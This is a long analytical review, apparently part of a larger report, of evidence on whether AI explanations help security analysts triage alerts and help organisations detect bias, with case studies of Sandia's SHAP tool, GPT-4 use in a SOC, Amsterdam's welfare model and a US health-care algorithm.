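| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Did the combination outperform both? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but it also did so without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The five successes were the mazes and four question-answering tasks. The 21 failures included the income predictions that Weerts and colleagues showed to students and the first of the two fraud experiments.

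The perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public when they did. The tasks also differed in other ways, so something besides verifiability may explain the successes. Outperforming both people and AI is also a demanding test, because an explanation could improve on the verdict alone without reaching that level.

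Still, the argument fits the earlier security examples. The web request itself, which anyone could read, settled the suspected SQL injection, whereas a SHAP share for "suspicious web request" would not have settled it. In the second fraud experiment, SHAP slowed the analysts down without improving accuracy, as both accounts would predict if the highlighted features didn't make fraud easier to verify.

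A failed check doesn't always prove the opposite answer. If the AI's route goes through a wall, that route is wrong, but another might still reach the same exit. Similarly, an analyst who finds that a rationale cites the wrong log entry hasn't ruled out an attack.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a more recent review of 35 experimental studies, also concludes that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or prevent overreliance. It found that both very technical and overly simple explanations could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Romeo and Conti recommend designs that encourage people to verify the AI's output independently. Their review excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish many experiments on explanations.

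### Answering before seeing the AI's verdict

One way to encourage independent checking is to have people give their own answer before they see the AI's. This could also prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which explanations caused anchoring when people saw them before forming their own answer.

Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's output. Another form is a compulsory wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but also made people follow the AI less often when it was right. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. These results are for cognitive forcing in general, so the effect of answering first may be larger or smaller.

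The time required is easier to estimate. An analyst who has to judge an alert before seeing the AI's verdict does all the usual work and then compares the two answers. The hypothetical queue of 109 alerts would still take about nine hours, plus the time for the comparisons, so most of the time savings expected from the AI would be lost.

A SOC could limit this drawback by requiring a first answer from analysts only where a wrong verdict would do the most damage, such as before closing an alert about an administrator's account. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw no verdicts missed far fewer of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly passed. But people may dislike the extra step, so few are likely to use it if it is optional.

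In hiring, if recruiters record their own assessments before they see the model's recommendations, an ethics officer can also compare the impact ratio of those assessments with that of the recruiters' later decisions. A lower ratio for the later decisions would suggest that the recommendations made them less fair, even if the recruiters say they ignore the recommendations.

### Applying the averages to rare attacks and whole models

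Haag's tasks included judging whether a meal was high in fat, a mushroom edible or an online comment toxic. An average over such tasks says little about rare attacks, because accuracy depends mostly on the common cases. In the invented queue of 109 alerts, 9 are real attacks:

| Illustration | Attacks caught (of 9) | Harmless alerts dismissed (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 8 | 80 | 80.7% |
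| Verdict and explanation | 6 | 84 | 82.6% |

The explanation raises accuracy by almost two points, more than Haag's average would suggest, but the analyst misses two more attacks. Most organisations would consider this a bad trade. A SOC that tests explanations should therefore report missed attacks separately from false alarms.

The AI's mistakes may also be rarer at work than in experiments. The maze AI was wrong one time in five, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research in which more accurate automation led people to trust it more and check it less. People using a very accurate detector could therefore be less likely to notice the few attacks it misses, and experiments with frequent errors may underestimate this problem.

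The averages are even less informative for ethics officers, because the experiments Haag combined measured decisions about individual cases, not whether someone correctly approved or rejected a model. Haag also excluded studies in which people predicted what a model would do, although auditors need this skill. Fok and Weld limit their argument in the same way, saying that faithful explanations may well be useful for finding faults in a model.

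An officer can also verify an explanation in ways that an analyst often can't, as with the test of employment gaps in the hiring example. The officer can use the explanation to decide what to test, and the test doesn't depend on trusting the explanation. The FairAware study can't show whether this leads officers to find more biases than they would from group results alone, because it had no comparison group.

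## Security teams at work: usage logs, field exercises and interviews

Experiments usually put the explanation on the screen already, but analysts at work have to decide whether to open it when they also have evidence from other tools and more alerts to review. What analysts say they want from explanations therefore only partly predicts what they use.

### What analysts ask for

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?*. The interviewees were nine Tier 1, eleven Tier 2 and four Tier 3 analysts. The survey included mock dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines.

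The interviewees mostly wanted a short summary, recognisable signs of an attack (such as a known malicious domain) and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions during triage. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one said. They did want to know why the system had raised an alert, as long as the reason was brief and was about the case rather than the algorithm.

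Interviewees also wanted information about their own organisation. One manager said a confidence score of 92% would mean more with context on how the system had calculated it, such as the logs or past incidents behind it. Another interviewee complained that a popular detection product had no information about the organisation. Analysts particularly need this information to recognise benign triggers.

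Participants were willing to accept the output of a less accurate model if its explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. A supplier could therefore make a weak detector more acceptable by improving its explanations, even if the detector caught no more attacks.

Rastogi and colleagues propose matching the amount of detail in an explanation to the analyst's role and the urgency of the alert. In their example, a Tier 1 analyst sees that a computer has contacted a malicious address, with advice to isolate the computer and escalate. The timeline of earlier failed logins appears only after escalation. This saves time, but the person who decides whether to escalate has the least evidence for checking the verdict. The researchers expect such designs to speed up triage, but their evidence is opinions from a survey and interviews, mostly with people they reached through professional networks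 and referrals.

An earlier study, *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), had partly different results. In it, Eriksson and Grov showed ten people from one SOC two alerts about a network scan. The first came from a handwritten rule that fires when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The second came from a neural network, and the interviewees saw it both without an explanation and with the top three features from LIME and SHAP.

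The rule's alert named the scanning tool. The SHAP table for the neural network's alert listed a protocol setting, a limit on how far a packet may travel and the size of a data window. The interviewees thought the neural network's alert required more knowledge, and that neither alert was quicker to analyze. But one liked the attributions because they showed features "I never would have thought of checking" and suggested where to start.

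Many of the ten participants wanted to understand the whole model, in more depth than SHAP or LIME allowed. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide such details from analysts. The two sets of answers may still be compatible, because Rastogi's interviewees were talking about triage, whereas participants in the earlier study were considering an unfamiliar kind of detector. An analyst could reasonably want a thorough introduction to a new model but almost no detail about how it works in each alert.

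### A tool that analysts rarely opened

Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy lab, produced an early record of what analysts did with explanations of live alerts. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues described adding their own explanation tool to the systems used by a team of 11 analysts.

A classifier labelled PDFs and document macros as malicious, benign or uncertain. The tool showed the ten features with the largest SHAP contributions as red and green bars. The researchers avoided interrupting anyone by changing the software to record clicks and mouse movements. The analysts already had an older explanation display, so the study compares two explanation displays and doesn't test how having an explanation compares with having none.

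The researchers collected data for 36 days before introducing the tool and 43 days after. The classifier produced 2,834 alerts in that time. Analysts promoted 17 of them to "events", which receive a deeper investigation, and the detailed results cover only these 17.

| Promoted events | Before the new tool | After the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9 | 8 |
| Analysts opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
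| Classifier gave a definite verdict | 9 | 7 |
| Analysts agreed with that verdict | 9 | 6 |
| Average time open, where analysts opened the explanation | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

The analysts opened an explanation for 22% of the events before the change and 25% after it. With the periods combined and the events treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the opening rate is about 7% to 50%. Even at the upper end, the analysts would have left half of the explanations unopened, so the study is fair evidence that they seldom used them for promoted events. It is much weaker evidence about the other 2,817 alerts, where an explanation might have helped someone recognise a false positive.

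Nyre-Yu and colleagues also conclude that the tool didn't improve the accuracy of decisions, but their data are too limited to support that. They recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether either was right. The analysts agreed with 15 of the 16 definite verdicts, and the investigation of the other event was still open. So few cases with so little disagreement could hardly have revealed a benefit or a harm.

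The times are no more informative, because the average of 724 minutes comes from two events, one that took 52 minutes and one that stayed open for almost a day. The researchers also hoped to measure trust with a questionnaire, but only one of the 11 analysts filled it in.

### Reasons for ignoring the explanation

Some of the reasons for the low use were practical. The classifier's verdict appeared in the main incident system, but the explanation was in a separate scanning program, inside a menu that analysts had to expand. The researchers held a training day, and some analysts who missed it said that was why they didn't use the tool. Analysts might have used the explanations more if they had been better placed on the screen.

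The researchers also found that checking the classifier wasn't part of the analysts' normal work. Other tools had already dealt with the obvious malware, so the remaining files were difficult, and detectors often disagreed about the same file. Working out why a detector had reached its verdict could take longer than examining the file. The explanation added a step without removing another, as the cost-of-checking account predicts.

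Opening the tool didn't necessarily save time either. Some features had names, such as "pdf text keyword view", that only someone familiar with the model was likely to understand. The list also didn't link to the part of the PDF that had produced a high value, so the analyst had to open the file to find it.

Ignoring an explanation isn't always a sign of overreliance. An analyst who never opens it may have accepted the verdict without thinking, or may have examined the file thoroughly. Of the 17 promoted events, 11 had a "benign" verdict, so the analysts probably had another reason to look more closely at them. Nyre-Yu and colleagues suggest that following the same steps for every alert, whichever detector raised it, may make analysts' work more consistent and less biased.

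### Why model maintainers were likelier users

After the disappointing result with analysts, the researchers interviewed three people who maintained the classifier or helped with its maintenance. Maintainers look for wrong predictions and borderline cases, then determine whether each file is malicious, sometimes by repeating an analyst's investigation. They then decide whether to add the file to the training data.

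Explanations suit model maintenance because they can show why the model made a mistake, which analysts rarely need to know to close an alert. Maintainers can also compare many files, and the person mainly responsible for this classifier did maintenance weekly or monthly, without the pressure of a queue.

The three interviewees found the existing display inadequate. All of them wanted a figure for the model's confidence, which it lacked. They also pointed out that it shows only ten of the model's hundreds of features. In an invented example, the ten listed contributions add up to +2.0 and the rest to −2.4. If the starting value is zero, the total is −0.4 and the file counts as benign, although the visible bars suggest it is malicious. The interviewees therefore wanted totals for and against "malicious". They also wanted definitions of the features, similar cases and the evidence behind each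 value.

Maintainers had a use for explanations, but the interviews do not show that explanations helped them repair the classifier. Three people with different roles are too few to represent the profession. Many SOCs would not benefit in the same way, because they buy detectors that only the supplier can retrain. Even at this organisation, the maintainers had no control over the models inside purchased tools.

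A similar division appeared at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre. Suh, Li and colleagues described their experience in *More Questions than Answers?* (2024) with a model that judges whether a Python file contains machine-learning code. The model was meant to help analysts find software that needed extra testing, and it didn't handle security alerts. The US Department of Defense funded the work.

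The researchers highlighted words in each file with both SHAP and LIME, hoping that two methods would give a more robust explanation than one. But SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong evidence for the model's answer while LIME marked it as strong evidence against. Technical tests had already shown that explanation methods disagree, and in this study the disagreement confused the people who were supposed to use the explanations. Some of them also thought that the highlights would automatically retrain the model and correct its mistakes.

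One user asked whether the model should be using words like "def" and "print", which are common in Python programs of every kind. This is a useful question for a maintainer. The highlights also showed that the model treated NumPy, a general mathematics library, as a sign of machine learning. One test file's name indicates that it uses NumPy without any machine learning, but the model gave it a score of 87.4% for containing machine learning. A developer could add more such files to the training data, while an analyst could do little except distrust the score.

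Suh and colleagues relied on informal demonstrations to analysts and other interested people, without a formal evaluation. Their account illustrates how conflicting explanations can confuse users, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether it leads to worse decisions.

### Questions about evidence instead of verdicts

Analysts did voluntarily use a different kind of help, GPT-4. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at eSentire, a security company that sells threat monitoring, asked it between May 2023 and March 2024. eSentire funded the research together with CSIRO, the Australian agency that also developed ContextBuddy.

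About 31% of the questions concerned computer commands. Analysts typically pasted in a command and asked what it did, and GPT-4 explained its parts and likely purpose. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

Most of these answers explained the evidence so that the analyst could classify the alert, rather than explaining why a model had classified it. This is closer to what Rastogi's interviewees asked for, and an analyst can check a statement about a command against the command's documentation.

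In a news release, CSIRO (2025) concluded that analysts preferred evidence and context to a direct answer. That may explain the 4%, but so may the tool's limits. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems or the internet, and the company prohibited analysts from entering confidential data. GPT-4 often lacked the information for a reliable verdict, so analysts had little reason to ask for one. They might ask for verdicts much more often from an agent that can search the logs itself.

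They may also have received verdicts they didn't ask for. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4's replies about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and possible risks. If someone asks what a command does and GPT-4 replies that it looks like an attempted break-in, the reply goes beyond neutral evidence. The researchers classified the questions in detail but not the replies, so they can't tell how often this happened.

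Use of the tool grew from fewer than 10 questions a day in the first summer to more than 30 a day in early 2024, but it remained very uneven across analysts. One analyst asked about 600 questions, while 34 of the 45 asked relatively few. Thirteen stopped using it within two months, most without any sign of frustration, although one stopped after two wrong answers in a row. The most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers excluded the heaviest users.

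These figures show that some analysts found the tool worth returning to. They don't show whether its answers were correct or whether the analysts made better decisions, because the researchers measured neither accuracy nor the time per alert. The participants were volunteers, and the 2023 version of GPT-4 is much older than current models. CSIRO has announced a follow-up that will use two years of data and examine the analysts' experiences.

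### Right verdicts with poor reasons

If analysts use evidence to form their own verdicts, they should be able to say what the evidence was. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this with 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. In April 2025, the analysts had 30 minutes to judge six past cases from their own SOC and write down the reason for each verdict. They could use their normal tools but no AI. The toolmaker Hilti partly funded the research.

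In the table, "false positive" includes benign triggers.

| Cause of the alert | Classification in the study | Right verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | False positive | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that the firewall allows | False positive | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | Real threat | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection check | False positive | 9 | 2 |
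| Wi-Fi device resending data | False positive | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined PowerShell script | Real threat | 10 | 4 |

The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but calling every case a false positive would have scored 67%. They wrote an explanation for 57 of their right verdicts. Moosmann and colleagues accepted 22 of those explanations (39%), which is 31% of all 72 decisions. The figures for the individual cases add up to 23 accepted explanations instead of 22, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

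The gap between recognising harmless activity and explaining it was clearest for the developers' traffic. Eleven analysts recognised this traffic as harmless, but only one correctly explained why. Some said it had simply looked normal. The scheduled scan was easier to explain because analysts could look up the scanning server in the SOC's list of devices and their roles.

The researchers rejected vague explanations as well as false ones, so the explanations outside the 39% were not all false. For the PowerShell script, they rejected the explanation that the security software had recognised the tool as malicious, because the same could be said of any alert from that software. They accepted an answer that called the script suspicious because it came from the Edge browser. The three reviewers initially agreed on 82% of their judgements, and one of them, who had access to inside information about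 the SOC, made the final decisions.

The format may also have made the analysts look worse. They had about five minutes per case, which most said was too little. They couldn't talk to colleagues, and some may have understood more than they wrote. More experienced or confident analysts didn't reliably give better explanations, though. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons, while another with a low opinion of their own skills gave several good ones.

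### Using analysts' answers as the correct ones

Researchers often need a correct answer to compare an explanation with, and an analyst's reason is an obvious candidate. Kalakoti and colleagues, for example, counted how many of the features that analysts considered decisive appeared in each attribution. If analysts' reasons miss the cause as often as they did in this exercise, an AI rationale that identifies the true cause could score badly for disagreeing with them, while one that merely repeats the alert's name might score well.

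A SOC that trains an agent on its old tickets would have the same problem. At the rates from this exercise, about five in six verdicts would be right, but fewer than half of the written reasons would be usable. It would make sense to store the verdict and the reason separately, and to check the reason against the logs before using it as training data or as the answer in a test. A colleague who hasn't seen the original note could do this check for a sample of tickets.

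Analysts' verdicts aren't always independent evidence either. In Microsoft's phishing trial, many analysts accepted the agent's wrong verdicts. If a maintainer later adds such decisions to the training data, the model's mistakes become confirmed labels. The Sandia interviews suggest how this could happen. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model, although the analysts usually agreed with it. A label is more useful if the ticket also records whether the analyst saw an AI verdict before deciding.

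Moosmann and colleagues list the Windows connection check as a false positive, but call it a true alarm in a footnote because that particular computer should never have sent such traffic. Whether an alert is correct can depend on whether the SOC is looking for attacks or for any activity that shouldn't be happening, and the SOC needs to decide which before it scores people or models.

Participants weren't allowed to use AI, so the exercise can't show whether an explanation would have improved their answers. They often complained that they lacked information, such as a computer's role or an address's owner, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the list of devices. A tool that showed these facts next to the alert might help more than one that ranked the features that had raised the alert's score.

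### A companion built with the analysts

Researchers in a 2025 project tried to provide this kind of help. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, in *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (2026), describe how two computer science students spent six months with a company's security staff, working remotely as the staff did. The students first observed the team and then handled alerts themselves. They and the analysts used language models to build three tools:

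- The query builder writes searches in the security platform's own query language.
- The asset tool finds computers that have stopped reporting to the platform and drafts an email to the owner for an employee to approve.
- The root-cause tool reads the alerts and logs from an incident and proposes a cause, contributing factors and remedies.

The query builder helps analysts find evidence. The platform's supplier offered a similar tool, but it couldn't use data that the company kept from the supplier. The internal version drew on documents where analysts and students had recorded the steps and searches for common investigations. Because much of this knowledge had never been written down, analysts were slow to produce the documents until the head of the SOC made it a priority. One analyst later said that the searches produced richer data for decisions and reduced the need to contact employees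 and wait for a reply.

The root-cause tool comes closer to offering an explanation, but of the incident rather than the model's reasoning. Analysts tried it on real incidents and asked for clearer recommendations and better safeguards. The researchers had few past reports to compare its output with because the company usually wrote them only after serious incidents. A proposed cause could therefore sound convincing when there was no reliable answer to check it against.

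Early versions disrupted the analysts' work. Many analysts didn't know how to use the tools or what data the tools could access, so the students changed the interface and let analysts add their own documents. A month after the students left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. One said the team used them when needed and learned more from them.

This result is more encouraging than the one at Sandia, and it supports involving analysts in the design. But it is based on what three people told researchers they had worked with for months, not on a log of what they opened. Hahn and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the tools or of the analysts' decisions, and they didn't compare versions with and without a rationale. Analysts may have kept the tools mainly because the tools saved time on searches. The researchers call for longer studies of how relying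 on language models to close tickets affects analysts' skills and judgement.

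## Bias checks in organisations: documented cases and interviews

In two well-documented cases, people found bias by comparing results between groups. One involved a welfare model in Amsterdam and the other a health-care algorithm in the United States. Neither investigation reports finding the bias through an explanation of a score, but it did help to know which inputs a model used and what it was trained to predict.

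### Why Amsterdam chose an interpretable model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to the city's investigators, who can request bank records and visit the applicant's home. The investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over this first selection from caseworkers. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

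The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The resulting article, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes a model trained on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city left out nationality and sex and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

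The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds the contributions up. In its basic form, the calculation is

$$\text{total} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

where β₀ is a starting value and *f*₁ turns the applicant's value for the first feature into a contribution. The model then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. SHAP has to estimate contributions for a model that may work quite differently, but here the contributions are the model's own calculation, so a list of them is faithful by design.

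The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, promised that staff could see which data had led to a flag. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) are less optimistic in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, an article in a Dutch law journal. They accept that the model was easier to explain than the one Rotterdam had used for its welfare checks, which combined more than 60 features in a single complex calculation. But the rule that turns each feature into a contribution still comes from complicated statistics, and an applicant who wants to contest a flag may not be able to follow it. All three belonged to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that had published its own advice on the Rotterdam model.

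### What the citizens' council noticed

In late 2021, the Smart Check team presented the model's purpose and variables to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected to variables such as year of birth because it considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. The team removed age and reduced the number of variables.

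This is the clearest example in the Amsterdam case of information about the model leading to a correction. But the council only needed a list of the inputs and a description of their use, which an ordinary table of variables could have provided even for a model that nobody could interpret.

The council also wanted the city to abandon the project, for a reason that explaining a score could not have addressed. It wrote in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate.

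### The bias that the city found before the pilot

In May 2022, the city's analytics team found that the first model was biased against migrants and men. The team had run it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators had rechecked the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The team then counted how often the model had wrongly flagged people from each group. Lighthouse Reports later confirmed the bias.

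The published results for the first model show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost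 twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

The chosen measure has a weakness, which follows from writing it as

$$\text{share wrongly flagged} = (1 - q)\,u$$

where *q* is the share of the group that really needs investigating and *u* is the share of the others that the model flags. The figures in the table imply that *q* was about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure to exactly 13.7%, *u* would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% for Dutch ones. The group totals would have been equal, but a non-Dutch person whose application was in order would still have been about 30% more likely to face an investigation.

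Those values of *q* depend on the investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. As with biased hiring records, if investigators were quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, the data would make migrants look riskier than they were, and the model's contributions couldn't reveal this.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers tended to make the opposite mistakes, wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

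### Correcting the model by reweighting the data

The city corrected the model by changing how much each past investigation counted in training. Among people whose applications had needed investigating, the team gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for people whose applications had not needed investigating.

Suppose, for example, that the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applications, of which 40 Western and 60 non-Western ones needed investigating. Multiplying the 40 by 1.25 and the 60 by 0.83 makes each group count as 50. For the applications that didn't need investigating, the 60 Western ones are multiplied by 0.83 and the 40 non-Western ones by 1.25, so these also count as 50 each. Nationality and risk are then no longer linked in the weighted data, so features that act as proxies for nationality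 are less useful to a model trained on them.

In tests after the correction, the model wrongly flagged about the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in an internal test it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew considerably, as expected when the groups' recorded rates differ. The model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people from the start, and the correction widened that gap too.

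The city missed the effect on parents because its bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found it by adding parents to the groups it compared. An officer could have done the same with little effort if the records showed who had children.

The correction adjusted the result without addressing what caused it. The published accounts don't say whether anyone used the model's contributions to identify which features had disadvantaged non-Western applicants, although this would have been fairly easy with an additive model. The team could have averaged each feature's contribution by nationality, as in the hiring example, and then checked whether the features with the largest differences were legitimate.

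### What changed in the live pilot

The city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time an investigation could affect the applicant. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction.

| Selection by | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
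| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation. Part of the reason was probably the cut-off of 0.56. More than half of the past investigations in the training data had found a problem, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work, so the model greatly overestimated how common problems were. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags but wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias.

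The city's account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on the design of the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the old selection entirely, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim about which method was better relies on comparing applications from different periods.

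It may be reasonable to call the bias results "inconclusive." Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 point fewer to 5 points more among women, so chance could explain it. If both rates were twice as high, the difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant. The published accounts don't give the counts needed to tell which case applies.

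If the bias was real, nobody has established its cause. The applicants may have changed since the test. The investigators' judgements may also have been a cause, because an application counts as wrongly flagged only if an investigator decides it didn't need investigating. As in the hiring example, comparing the average contributions for the old and new applicants could have shown whether the applicants had changed, but not whether the investigators had become more lenient towards some of them.

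### Why the city stopped

In November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project manager said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

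The selection process was still biased after the city stopped using the model. Caseworkers went back to making the selections, although the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly selected women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, criticised the return to caseworkers for this reason.

### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

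Amsterdam's officials could measure wrong flags because investigators checked the applications, but in an earlier case the usual comparisons would have missed the bias. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. They obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital.

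The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of this top group, so the algorithm selected them at roughly 1.5 times the rate of white patients. An officer who calculated only the impact ratio might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

The researchers instead compared the health of patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help. The researchers estimated that removing this difference would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

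The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and for that purpose it was about equally accurate for both groups. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. If *R* is the score, *C* the later cost and *H* the number of illnesses, the problem is that

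$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{white}] \quad\text{but}\quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

In words, patients with the same score cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker.

### What a feature attribution would have missed

Two hypothetical patients both have diabetes and heart failure. Care for one cost $12,000 last year. Care for the other cost $7,000 because she had no transport to the clinic and missed half her appointments. An attribution would correctly show that her lower costs had reduced her score. A reviewer would probably find this sensible, because past costs predict future costs well.

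The mistake was choosing costs as the prediction target. An attribution divides the algorithm's score among its inputs, so it gives no share to the target. A reviewer who saw previous costs at the top of every attribution list might wonder whether costs were a good measure of need, but would have to check the patients' health records to find out.

Comparing average attributions between groups could also have misled the reviewer, because that method starts from a difference in average scores. A sicker group can have higher average scores than a healthier one and still get too little help.

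Knowing that the algorithm predicted total costs helped the researchers correct its bias. When they trained a model to predict chronic illnesses instead, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, and a version that predicted a combination of health and costs reduced the bias by 84%. This correction depended on an everyday explanation of what the developers had built the algorithm to do, not on an attribution for any patient.

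Similarly, Amsterdam's model predicted whether an investigator would consider an application worth investigating, which isn't quite the same as predicting whether the applicant had made a serious mistake.

### How practitioners look for bias

Interviews suggest that many teams begin with less information than was available in either of these investigations. For the earlier study *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and surveyed 267 more. Most of the study's researchers worked for Microsoft. Teams often learned of a problem from customers' complaints or news reports, and they often lacked the data on protected attributes that they needed to compare groups.

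To correct a problem, the interviewees usually looked to the training data first, while much of the fairness research at the time focused on changing the algorithm. They wanted help deciding what data to collect and which groups to examine. An attribution can't help with either decision, because it describes how the model uses the data it already has.

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues found similar difficulties among 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Participants struggled to choose performance measures and to identify the people and groups most likely to be affected. Amsterdam's omission of parents suggests that even a careful team can miss an affected group.

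Explanations could still help once a team has found a problem, but only if the team reads them correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists correctly read explanations from two tools, SHAP and an additive model of the same general type as Amsterdam's. Five of the six researchers worked for Microsoft, which develops one of the tools.

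The researchers first interviewed 11 data scientists while they explored a model of people's incomes. The researchers had planted mistakes in the data, such as filling in missing ages with the average age. Some participants noticed an odd pattern in the charts but invented a plausible reason for it instead of checking the data. Others took the charts at face value, or trusted a tool because it was publicly available and widely used.

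A survey of 197 data scientists supported these observations. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, but many were still willing to rely on them. Participants did better with the additive model than with SHAP, so Amsterdam's choice of the additive model may have made misreadings less likely. The study had no group working without a tool, so it doesn't show whether professionals would have found more mistakes without explanations.

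These data scientists resemble model maintainers more than ethics officers. The maintainers at Sandia wanted explanations, but the results from Kaur and colleagues suggest that people who want explanations can still misread them.

### Fairness toolkits in use

Toolkits that calculate group measures avoid some of these problems, because a selection rate is easier to interpret than a chart of contributions. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners to think aloud while using such toolkits. The participants wanted more guidance on applying the measures to their own products and on discussing the results with non-technical colleagues.

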